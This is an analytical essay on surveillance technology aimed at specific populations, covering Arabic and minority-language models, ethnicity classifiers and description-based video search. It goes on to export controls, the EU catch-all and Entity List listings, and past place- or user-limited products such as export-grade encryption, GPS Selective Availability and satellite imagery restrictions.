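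The evidence that the project existed is strong and includes a public lecture, an executive's on-the-record comments, and accounts from unnamed sources. The figure of 100 billion words comes from one person. The reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed the model or exactly how it would use it, and the army did not answer their specific questions. Sources said that smaller language models already transcribed and translated conversations and picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation, and that these tools had led to more arrests. These reports about the smaller models suggest what the large one is for.

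The investigation doesn't show the model being used on anyone but Palestinians, but people outside the occupied territories speak similar dialects. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of Israel's population, and many speak much as their relatives in the West Bank do. Jordanian, Lebanese and Syrian speech is also close. Sayedoff said the aim was to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic", so the training set probably extended well beyond one population. If Israel wanted a tool that worked on West Bank messages but not on those of its own Arab citizens, it would face the same difficulty as the lawmaker. Training on more Palestinian conversations would probably improve the model on both.

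Interception normally supplies the messages that a finished system reads, but in this project it also supplied the material for building the system. A legal limit on whose calls the unit could record would therefore have restricted the capability as well as its use. It is uncertain how far that still holds, because Sayedoff was describing the models available soon after ChatGPT appeared, and commercial models may have become better at dialects since then.

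### Labels for ethnicity

An ordinary face recognition system compares faces without reporting anyone's ethnicity. A police force that wants an alert whenever a Uyghur passes a camera needs a classifier, software that assigns each face to a category. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, a report to an unofficial tribunal in London, describes such a classifier as a separate technology that requires significant investment. He estimates that a developer would need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours to prepare them. Labelling may be most of the work, since Neto and colleagues needed only one extra layer on a finished face recognition model to sort faces into four groups, though those groups were much broader.

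Healy works for IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry and has found most of the public evidence on these products. Much of it comes from the sellers' own documents:

- A 2018 test report by Huawei and Megvii, a face recognition company, recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed.
- Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described police software with "real-time Uyghur warnings".
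- A guide to Alibaba's cloud service listed whether a face was Uyghur among the attributes it could detect, apparently for moderating online images.
- Hikvision, the largest maker, advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese. IPVM reported in November 2019 that Hikvision deleted the page after being asked about it.

These documents show what companies offered, but not how well it worked. Hikvision claimed an accuracy of at least 90 percent and published no test. Even if the system were 90 percent accurate for both Uyghurs and everyone else, nearly all the alerts would be wrong in a city with few Uyghurs. If 100,000 people passed a camera and 100 of them were Uyghur, the system would correctly flag 90 Uyghurs and wrongly flag 9,990 other people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. A feature aimed at one group can therefore expose many more people outside it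 to police attention.

The classifiers targeted one minority, but their use was not limited to that minority's homeland. Healy found tenders for Uyghur detection in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a $6 million contract from December 2022 in Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan. The contract did not go to Hikvision directly, but it specified a Hikvision product that included Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". National police standards probably helped make the feature routine. A 2017 draft specified "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" recognition, and a published standard from the same year specified "ethnicity" without naming a group.

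The vendor did not reliably remove the feature when it said it had, either. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that in 2020 Hikvision acknowledged having offered minority recognition and said it had removed it. Three years later, Rollet and Kashga (2023) reported that a guide to the company's newest software still listed whether a person belonged to an ethnic minority. Hikvision, by then under US sanctions, deleted that listing too. The listing contradicts the company's claim that it had dropped the function, but does not prove that police had switched it on.

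Coarser versions have appeared outside China. VOA's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023) reports that Dahua sold such cameras in Europe and defended the function as a basic feature. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* found that four Russian companies offered similar features, with labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "White". Neither IPVM nor Reuters could confirm that Russian police used them. One of the companies, VisionLabs, said it had sold no licences.

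AxxonSoft, one of the four Russian companies, said its software could not tell Central Asian migrants from Russian citizens, because Russia's own citizens come from so many ethnic groups. The company had an interest in playing the feature down, but its explanation is sound, because the software classifies people by appearance, which doesn't reveal migration status. Tevian, another of the four, thought that a police force intent on racial profiling would not use ethnic classification, because it would probably already have everyone's photograph, and ordinary face recognition would be easier and more accurate.

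Xinjiang shows that a government can use its records to target a group. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that administrators there logged people as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale, and deducted points for growing a beard or for being Uyghur. Chinese identity records state each citizen's official ethnic group, so a camera system that has matched a face to a record doesn't need a classifier to determine ethnicity. A classifier lets the system also flag people it has not identified, such as a visitor whose photograph is missing from the local gallery.

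### One kind of video search for many targets

Older video tools offered a few dozen preset searches, including ethnic labels. Newer tools accept a written description, such as two men handing over a bag or a vehicle that keeps passing the same spot, and search for matching footage across thousands of cameras. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times report, traces the earliest known working version of these newer tools to about 2023.

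Several governments reportedly use this kind of search on different populations. Israeli intelligence applied it to hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. The agency studied the habits of senior officials' bodyguards and, with help from human sources, learned when and where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his aides on February 28, 2026. Khamenei was killed at that meeting. An official from an unnamed European country said their government uses the technology in its own cities. Chinese procurement records show purchases of software that retrieves footage from written prompts.

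Conntour, a small Tel Aviv company, sells to both Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry. Another company, Airis, sells a system for finding people who behave like smugglers or cartel members. According to Calcalist's *How Israel’s AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence*, Airis also belongs to a US Army technology programme.

Most of the officials in the Financial Times report are unnamed, and the companies have a product to promote. The report does not identify the software Israel used in Iran, so it is stronger evidence that many states use the same technique than that they use the same product. Conntour's client list is the closest thing to evidence of a shared product.

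Access to the cameras and knowledge of the targets made Israel's operation in Iran specific to that country. During protests in December 2025, Israel hacked cameras that the Iranian government had just installed to watch the crowds. The footage helped identify members of the Basij, a paramilitary force. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, Israel could identify the members even though many had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. Iran had also hacked cameras in Israel, but it got little from them because it lacked the software to analyze the footage. That software is the general component, and a company can sell it to any government.

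Iran had installed the cameras on its own territory to monitor Iranians, but in this operation a foreign state used them against Iran's leaders. In response, Russia's security services shut down parts of the system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet.

The technique has limits. Israel spent vast resources searching Gaza for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, including on software that analysed how people walk, but never located him. Soldiers killed him in a chance encounter in October 2024. A drone had filmed him beforehand, but he was not recognised because he had covered his face. The technology has improved since then, but it still can't search for features that the camera doesn't capture.

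### The parts that belonged to one population

In all these cases the builders could take the basic methods and the hardware from elsewhere. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that the Huawei and Megvii system listed an Nvidia chip among its components, a type of chip that data centres use for many AI tasks. What differed was the part that tied each system to its targets:

| System | Specific to the population | General | Reach beyond the original target |
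|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese minority-language models | Text and speech in each language | Language-model methods, servers | Planned for Belt and Road countries; use there unconfirmed |
| Ethnic classifiers | Labelled faces and the category reported | Cameras, chips, face recognition methods | Contracts in several Chinese provinces; coarser labels on sale abroad |
| Israeli army's Arabic model | Intercepted conversations in spoken dialects | Language-model methods, industry expertise | Other speakers of the same dialects (inferred) |
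| Video search by description | Camera access, search terms, other intelligence | The model and the search software | Reported use by several states on different targets |

The language models needed the most fundamental additions because they could not read the language at all. Now that they can, they could be used to monitor any speaker. A developer could withhold this ability only from all speakers at once, including those who want the model for translation or schoolwork. A Tibetan model that finds dissent could also help a Tibetan patient understand a doctor.

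Video search tools that accept any description have almost no population-specific part that a seller could withhold. They are also harder to inspect because they have no preset list of categories. IPVM found the ethnic classifiers because companies had listed the categories in product guides. None of the reports shows anyone using video search tools to search by ethnicity, but a regulator who wanted to rule it out would have to test each tool or examine the operators' search records.

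An ethnic label is much easier to remove. AxxonSoft said it had disabled the function in its software, and its customers could presumably still recognise faces. A ban on reporting ethnicity would have little effect on most legitimate buyers, and it would apply wherever the camera was and whoever was watching. It would stop automatic alerts about unidentified members of a group, but a police force could still recognise the same people one by one and read their ethnicity in a file.

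## What export controls have learned about capability and end use

Companies sell many of these systems across borders, and governments can try to stop them with export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to another country. The controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Most surveillance technology is dual-use, so export officials have long had to decide, as lawmakers do, whether to restrict a tool based on what it can do, what the buyer will do with it, or who the buyer is.

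Export law can't solve her problem, because her immigration agency is in her own country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that US export rules don't cover activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreigners. But the record of these rules shows how each kind of restriction has worked in practice.

### How a licence decision works

An exporter has to answer four questions before shipping:

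1. Is the item on a control list? The EU's list has more than 1,800 entries in ten categories, and the United States has its own, the Commerce Control List.
2. Who will receive it, and in which country? A listed item may need a licence for one destination and not for another. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, even with ordinary goods.
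3. What will the recipient use it for? A catch-all control can require a licence for an unlisted item if the use is a forbidden one, such as building a missile.
4. What does the exporter know about that use?

A catch-all control usually applies only to exporters who know of the forbidden use. CSET explains that in American law, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. Exporters must also clear up any "red flags", odd circumstances that suggest a forbidden use or user. The government can settle the matter by telling a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

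A company in the EU that wants to sell a face recognition model to a police force outside the Union could need an export licence, even though the EU's control list has no entry for face recognition. The list covers equipment for intercepting phone calls, systems for monitoring internet traffic and tools for delivering spyware. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, but it applies only to those "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people, using data from information or telecommunication systems.

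The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of an item's design, though not necessarily its only use. Face recognition does not qualify automatically, since people also use it to log in. Software that analyses stored video might qualify. If a company built its model for bank log-ins and later found a police customer, Article 5's catch-all probably doesn't apply, whatever the police intend. It may well apply to a product built for searching recorded footage without people's knowledge, even if the neural network is the same.

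For that second product, the company next looks at the buyer. Red flags include close ties to a government with a record of repression, and evidence that someone has already misused a similar item. One red flag concerns the people watched. It is raised by information that someone has used the item for unlawful surveillance of an EU citizen. The guidelines have no equivalent flag for the destination's own citizens, but the police force's treatment of them matters to the next question, whether the sale is connected with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Using the product to identify everyone at an opposition rally could be connected with such abuses, but using it to find a missing child would not be.

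Finally, the company must notify its national authority if it is "aware" of such a use. Under the guidelines, this means positive knowledge, not just knowing that the use is possible, though the company must take steps to inform itself. The company has something to report if the police have asked in an email whether the software can pick out protesters, but it may not if they have only written "public safety" on the form. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. It can also require one on its own initiative, under a lower threshold, if it finds that the item "may be" intended for repression.

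The same sale from the United States would face different tests. American crime-control rules cover polygraphs and fingerprint analysers. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which runs the Commerce Department's dual-use controls, proposed adding face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. It also proposed requiring a licence for any listed item going to police and security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo or broader sanctions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's 2026 summary of the department's plans, does not list the face recognition proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn.

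Without those changes, the model would be EAR99, the Bureau of Industry and Security's label for items under its authority that are not on the list. The exporter would need a licence mainly if the destination were under a general embargo, if the police force were on the Entity List, or if the bureau told the exporter to apply. The established American catch-all controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and, since 2021, military intelligence, but not ordinary police work, even when it is repressive.

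### What a capability list can describe

A good control list entry lets an engineer decide whether a product is covered without knowing anything about the customer. The EU's entry for internet surveillance systems nearly meets this standard. It covers only systems that work on a national-scale network, analyse and index the traffic, let an operator search it by personal identifiers, and map the relationships between people. The entry excludes social networks and commercial search engines because they process data that users provide themselves.

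That entry dates from a 2013 decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that keeps common control lists. The same decision added an entry for intrusion software, which secretly gives an operator access to a phone or computer. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that the decision followed revelations about European surveillance technology in North Africa and a campaign by privacy and human rights groups. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so each government decides how to apply the lists.

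The intrusion entry led to a long dispute about its breadth. To repair a security flaw, a researcher often has to write code that exploits it and send that code to a colleague or the software's maker in another country. The same code could be the core of a spyware product. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they would need licences for everyday defensive work. The member governments narrowed the entry in 2017, exempting people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The current EU version covers systems for creating, directing or delivering intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Council of the European Union notes that the control is not meant to affect security researchers.

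The dispute arose because the entry described a capability that attackers and defenders need in nearly the same form. The problem is worse for limits based on target population. The drafters could exempt activities that defenders can describe, such as reporting a flaw, but no comparable wording separates a model that recognises Uyghurs from one that recognises everyone, including Uyghurs.

Lists also lag behind the technology. The EU began revising its dual-use rules in 2011, the European Commission proposed a new regulation in 2016, and it took effect in September 2021. Routine updates are quicker but still slow. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) describes an update that applied from November 2024 and implemented decisions the international groups had made in 2023. The update added nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical ingredients and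 noise reduction equipment. The Commission has also proposed adding items that delays have kept these groups from agreeing on.

American exporters raised similar complaints when the Bureau of Industry and Security asked in 2020 about controls on surveillance technology. Of 22 public comments, 11 favoured controls based on use and user over lists. Commenters argued that the items are so common and have so many purposes that a list would be too broad and soon out of date. Carmakers, for example, were developing face recognition to unlock and start cars. Many of these commenters had products to sell, but the bureau took the point seriously enough to write exclusions into its 2024 proposal. The list would exclude systems that only confirm a person's right to open a phone, car or building, and software used only to detect people or objects. The bureau expected fewer than 200 licence applications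 as a result.

Those exclusions work for finished products but not for the models inside them. The same network can produce the templates for unlocking a phone and for a police search, and the buyer can supply the gallery. The exclusion for detecting objects has a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues found that a search model trained only on objects was almost as good at finding people as one also trained on people. An exporter could truthfully describe a product built on the object-only model as an object search tool.

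### Algorithms, training data and models

AI exports are often code, data or weights rather than machines that an official can measure. In its 2026 analysis, SIPRI explains how two older legal tests apply to such exports. Under the "specially designed" test, software is controlled if someone designed or modified it to develop, produce or use a listed item. The "required" test covers technology, which in export law means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Technology is controlled only if the product needs it to reach the performance or perform the function that put the product on the list. An AI model can count as either software or technology.

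Basic learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test because the same algorithm can train a tumour detector or a targeting system. Developers also usually publish them, which generally exempts them anyway. Raw data are nearly as ambiguous, but developers' intentions start to show as they select, structure and label the data. SIPRI therefore suggests looking for evidence at each stage of development, including in the goal set for the model, the preparation of the data and the categories the model learns to report.

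Many arms producers label their own data or commission a purpose-built private data set, which makes it easier to tell whether the data are required for a controlled weapon. A general model sold off the shelf offers no such evidence, because its training data may come from much of the internet and its developer may never have considered that a police force would buy it. SIPRI concludes that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

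Even when a dataset contains thousands of photographs labelled "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur", its purpose is uncertain. Gwilliam and colleagues used faces sorted into ethnic groups to study bias, and an auditor might want Uyghur labels to check whether a product works badly on Uyghurs. To judge the purpose, an official would have to look at who made the dataset and who ordered it.

The "required" test also depends on there being a listed item. If a control list doesn't include face recognition, a set of labelled Uyghur faces isn't required for anything on it, even if the set's purpose is clear. SIPRI suggests adding specific AI technologies such as face recognition to the lists, with technical parameters that would help classify the associated data and models.

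That would still miss many systems, because the part that is easiest to classify often never crosses a border. The Israeli army and the Chinese universities gathered their language data themselves, and most of what such projects take from abroad is general-purpose.

### A catch-all that depends on the exporter

The EU's catch-all was supposed to cover products that the lists missed. The European Commission counted 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024. National authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 percent of decisions. That was down from about 6 percent in 2023, when they granted 330 and refused 20.

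The refusal rate may be low because authorities approve nearly everything, or because companies don't apply for licences they expect to be refused. The breakdown by product is better evidence of how often the catch-all is used. Of the 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software, all of which are on the list. If each application was for one type of item, at most 23 were for anything else, including the other listed types. Few companies, if any, therefore applied for a licence because of the catch-all.

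One likely reason is that it asks companies to report on their own customers, which Human Rights Watch points out is against their interest. The guidelines encourage exporters to look for red flags but don't oblige them to. Germany's export authority is stricter in its leaflet for companies, which warns that deliberately ignoring an obvious sign may amount to awareness. But to prove awareness, an authority would need the company's emails or a witness.

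The licences authorities grant are hard to examine. Under Commission guidance in place since January 2024, member states report item types and destinations separately, so the published figures rarely show which country received which items. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that fuller figures might identify the exporters, because so few companies export such items. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their data, and only seven supplied it.

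Those seven responses showed that two governments had licensed exports to countries where researchers had already documented surveillance of journalists and activists. Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had assessed the sale and found no risk of human rights violations. Bulgaria's minister said the country does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments.

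Licensing records published a month later, and described in Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), show that Bulgaria granted one-year licences between 2018 and 2023 to export technology from a company called Circles to Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Brazil and other countries. According to security researchers, one Circles product can track phones and intercept calls by exploiting weaknesses in the international phone network. A licence does not prove that the product was delivered or misused. But these were listed items, and the authorities had plenty of public evidence about the buyers. The obstacle in these cases was more how the authorities judged the risk than a lack of knowledge. Human Rights Watch thinks the regulation's instruction to consider human rights is too weak.

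An export licence for one country also doesn't confine surveillance to people in that country. Researchers at Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, found that Azerbaijan had probably used the Israeli spyware Pegasus on the phones of activists in Armenia. Rwanda, too, monitors its critics abroad.

Because the "specially designed" test depends on the designer's purpose, it can exclude a powerful tool that a test of capability would cover. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes devices that can bypass a phone's passcode and extract its messages, photographs and location history. Trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. Sweden's export authority said such tools may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance if covert surveillance was not their main purpose. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused the devices.

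For 2024, member states reported 1,353 compliance audits and the equivalent of 415 full-time staff working on all dual-use controls. They recorded 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. These figures cover everything from nuclear materials to machine tools, and the Commission does not say how many involved surveillance. The rise in recorded infringements could mean more violations or better detection. The audits examine exporters, so they don't show how a foreign police force used what it bought.

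The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced in June that a review of the whole regulation had begun, with public consultations planned for July. The review is meant to identify shortcomings in the current system and may eventually provide more information.

### Listing the buyer

The United States took a different approach to Xinjiang by naming the organisations involved. According to *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in October 2019 over the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Eight were technology companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and the face recognition company SenseTime. American suppliers then needed a licence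 to send them anything covered by US export rules. In *US Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms* (2019), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients to expect a presumption of refusal.

This kind of control is simple for the exporter, who only has to check a name, and the regulator doesn't have to define face recognition. But the bureau listed these companies for conduct affecting one population, and the restriction applies to every product they make, including a traffic camera for Shanghai. It also leaves the police in Xinjiang free to buy from any company that isn't on the list.

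Observers disagreed about how much the listing would hurt. John Honovich, the founder of IPVM, said in The Business Standard's *US adds eight Chinese firms to trade blacklist* that the effect on Hikvision and Dahua would be "devastating", since both relied on American suppliers such as Intel, Nvidia and Seagate. TechNode's *China closes ranks as AI firms join Huawei on US blacklist* (2019) predicted a limited effect on SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and noted that Megvii earned less than 5 percent of its revenue abroad. That figure is weak evidence for the prediction, because the listing cut off supplies, and a company that sells only in China may still depend on American chips.

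The later evidence is thin and consists mostly of individual products and contracts. Good studies of the listings' overall effect are hard to find. The available evidence suggests that the listing did not end the sales that prompted it. Seven months after the listing, a Wire China headline described SenseTime as *Banned But Not Broken* (2020). The Hainan contract for Hikvision's Uyghur detection came three years after the listing, and the cameras reportedly still used Nvidia chips. Hikvision might have bought those chips before the listing or through a distributor. The companies might also have grown faster or sold better systems without the listing. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare their supplies, costs and product quality with those of similar unlisted companies.

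Listed companies can also try to buy through intermediaries. In 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to unlisted affiliates of listed organisations, to stop them from filling that role. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended this Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, with the restrictions due to return a year later. Even in force, the rule would not cover an independent trader who buys a chip or a model and resells it. By July 2024 the bureau had listed 103 organisations for human rights reasons, which is few compared with the number of police forces, contractors and resellers that might buy surveillance technology.

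### General models after delivery

These problems are most acute for general models, such as a large language model that can translate a school lesson or search a million private messages for dissent. Many people argue that only a rule about use makes sense for such models. A technical specification has to describe something that harmful models have and harmless ones lack, but here the same model can be used for either purpose. Further training does not solve this, because improvements aimed at one language or group usually spread to others. An end-use rule can prohibit the harm directly and even specify the population, for instance by forbidding the use of a model to track Uyghurs, which no technical threshold could do.

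American experience with lists for AI gives this view some support. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies had imposed few of them since Congress passed the current export law in 2018. The existing controls covered only specialised software whose weights are not public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It later informally rescinded the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The change of administration was probably a bigger reason than any technical flaw, so the episode is weak evidence of whether such a list could work.

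Current law has almost no end-use controls on surveillance with general-purpose models. The EU's catch-all, Article 5, applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance. A company could know that a foreign police force will use its language model against dissidents and still fall outside Article 5, because it built the model for other purposes. The American catch-alls for weapons of mass destruction apply to any item, but not to police surveillance. A true end-use rule would have to cover any item, as the American catch-alls do, and aim to protect human rights, as the European one does.

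The objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule after delivery. A police force that receives the weights can copy them, fine-tune them for a new target and run them on its own computers. It can promise in writing to search only for missing children, but the exporting state has no right to inspect its servers, and the searches leave no trace outside the building. Some exporters don't realise that they are exporting, and the authorities may not notice the delivery either. SIPRI points out that transfers of software and data are much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods, so proving a violation takes special investigations such as audits with digital forensics.

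Expiring licences help only if the buyer keeps needing the seller. Bulgaria's licences lasted a year, so officials could refuse a new one each year. This could matter for a product that needs updates or continued access to a phone network. Model weights, however, keep working after the licence expires. The police might miss later improvements, but they would keep every capability delivered to them.

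A partial remedy is to restrict the help people give instead of the item. American rules can forbid "U.S. persons" from supporting certain foreign activities, even when the software involved is foreign or free to download. The term is broader in export law than in surveillance law because it also covers American companies' foreign branches and anyone in the United States. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Commerce Department to extend these rules to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. CSET thought the power could be useful where officials cannot define a clear technical threshold for a dangerous AI system. The 2024 proposal would have used it, but only for security bodies named on the Entity List. Such a rule could stop an American engineer from adapting an open model for a repressive police force, but it would not stop the force's own engineers from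 doing so.

The two arguments are about different stages, and both are largely right. End use is the best basis for deciding whether to allow a sale, but the exporting state has most of its power before delivery, when it can still refuse. So an end-use rule for general models has to rest mainly on a judgement about the buyer. If officials believe that a police force will use a model to repress a minority, refusing the sale may delay the repression, provided that no comparable model can be downloaded or obtained from another country. If they instead approve the sale on condition that the force watches only permitted people, the minority has little more protection than the buyer's promise.

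## Products limited by place or by target

Some suppliers build limits into the product instead of relying on a buyer's promise. They sell certain customers a weaker version, or one that won't work for certain places or on certain phones. Such limits on encryption, satellite navigation, satellite images and spyware have lasted long enough to show when they hold.

### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 software makers could get quick approval for products with keys no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion. An intelligence agency could try them all, but the 128-bit keys available to Americans had far too many values for that. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a strong edition in the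 United States and Canada and a weak one everywhere else.

The rule sorted people by where they obtained the software. People use a browser's encryption to protect their own messages, so the weak keys exposed the customers themselves to surveillance. But Netscape couldn't control where a copy went after the download. Programmers abroad also wrote their own encryption, and a free Australian program called Fortify restored full strength to exported copies of Netscape's browser. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days on spare computers, so the weak edition no longer protected users even from amateurs. The US government dropped most of the limits on commercial products in January 2000.

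The weak setting outlived the rule. Web servers had supported both strengths so that they could communicate with both editions, and many operators never switched the weak one off. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

1. A visitor's browser asks a website for ordinary strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network, perhaps in a café, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
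3. The server replies with a 512-bit key of a different type, short by modern standards. Because of a bug, the browser accepts a key it didn't ask for.
4. The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused one key for a long time, so the attacker could do this once and then read the traffic of later visitors.

The attack worked on Americans as well as foreigners, even though the weakness was meant for foreign customers and the government had stopped asking for it fifteen years earlier. The website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, was among those exposed. Logjam, a related attack a few months later, affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack widely.

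### Civilian GPS

The US military had far more control over GPS, because every receiver depends on signals that its satellites send continuously. On 25 March 1990 it began deliberately degrading the civilian signal, a practice it named Selective Availability. The government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* explain that the satellites altered their clock signals and part of the orbital data they broadcast, which put civilian receivers off by about 100 metres. The alterations followed a code, and according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), military receivers contained a security module that removed the error completely.

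The limit on GPS accuracy depended on the user rather than the location. The government's web page *Selective Availability* explains that the degradation was worldwide and couldn't be applied to a single region. A fishing boat off Maine therefore got the same poor accuracy as an enemy gunner.

Many American soldiers in the Gulf War also used civilian GPS receivers, which they had bought or received from their families, because the military had too few of its own. The Pentagon stopped degrading the civilian signal so that those receivers would work properly, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* recounts, and later resumed the degradation.

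Civilians also learned to cancel the error. A station at a precisely surveyed point can calculate its true distance from each satellite. If the degraded signal makes that distance look 60 metres too long, the station broadcasts the difference, and nearby receivers subtract it. This technique, called differential GPS, also removes natural errors. It gave positions accurate to between 1 and 3 metres, compared with 10 to 20 metres for ordinary GPS without any degradation. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for shipping, so one part of the US government was removing an error that another part had added.

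In 1995 the National Academies advised the government to set the error to zero immediately. President Clinton promised in 1996 to end the practice within ten years and did so on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), he cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and threat assessments that predicted minimal harm to national security. The timing surprised the industry. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories about it, including a wish to undercut Galileo, Europe's planned satellite system. It also suggested that the military had studied the feature and concluded it was no longer needed, which is plausible given the corrections.

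Another reason Clinton gave was that the military could now deny GPS signals in a chosen region. The government thus replaced a limit based on who was using the receiver with one based on where the receiver was. Regional denial affects everyone in the area, including civilians, but not users elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the signal-degrading feature.

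### Satellite images of Israel

A company that photographs the earth knows what ground each picture shows, so it can easily reduce the detail over one territory. American law has required this for Israel since 1996. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, the government may license a company to collect or sell satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources, which regulators interpret as foreign commercial sources. The limit applies no matter who buys the images. An analyst pointed out to NPR (2023) that the law does not give the United States the same protection.

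From 1998 the limit was 2 metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground 2 metres across. Zerbini and Fradley, in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, compare Google Earth's pictures of two ancient sites 35 kilometres apart. The picture of the site in Jordan is sharp, but the one of the site at Jericho, in the West Bank, is blurred, probably because the company took it at 0.5 metres and then reduced the resolution. The amendment names only Israel, but American regulators applied it to the Palestinian territories as well. Zerbini and Fradley, who are archaeologists, could not see looters' pits at 2 metres.

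The limit was effective while most imaging satellites were under American jurisdiction, according to *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers 2020), a briefing for the regulator's advisory committee. That began to change in December 2011, when the first of two French Pléiades satellites went into orbit. Together they soon covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.5 metres. By 2020, twelve companies in eight foreign countries operated satellites that could take sharper images than the 2-metre limit allowed. Resellers in the United States didn't need a licence, so they could sell sharp foreign images of Tel Aviv, while American satellite operators could not sell equally sharp images of their own.

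The regulator nevertheless kept the limit at 2 metres when it reviewed the market in 2018. Two years later it contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and the rest gave no clear answer. The best sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made that the new limit. A company executive told the trade publication Payload that the government lifted its other resolution limits on American satellite companies in August 2023 but kept the one over Israel.

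The 2-metre limit therefore lasted about eight years after a foreign company began selling sharper images. Zerbini and Fradley blame habit, since the market had come to treat 2 metres as a fixed standard and few people noticed that the law tied the limit to foreign competition. During those years, a government or a well-funded agency could buy French images, as a United Nations team did to assess damage in Gaza in 2014, but people who relied on free maps still got blurred ones.

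### The Middle East blackout of 2026

The United States used the same method over a much larger area after it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April, at the government's request, it began indefinitely withholding all such images taken since 9 March, except those it approved case by case. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that a competitor, Vantor, said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own controls.

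The U.S. government could restrict satellite imagery without a new law because it is the companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes in its summary of a New York Times opinion piece. The restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet reopened about 250,000 images in early July, according to the Russian-language *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026), but for much of the year researchers could not buy high-resolution images that had been on general sale.

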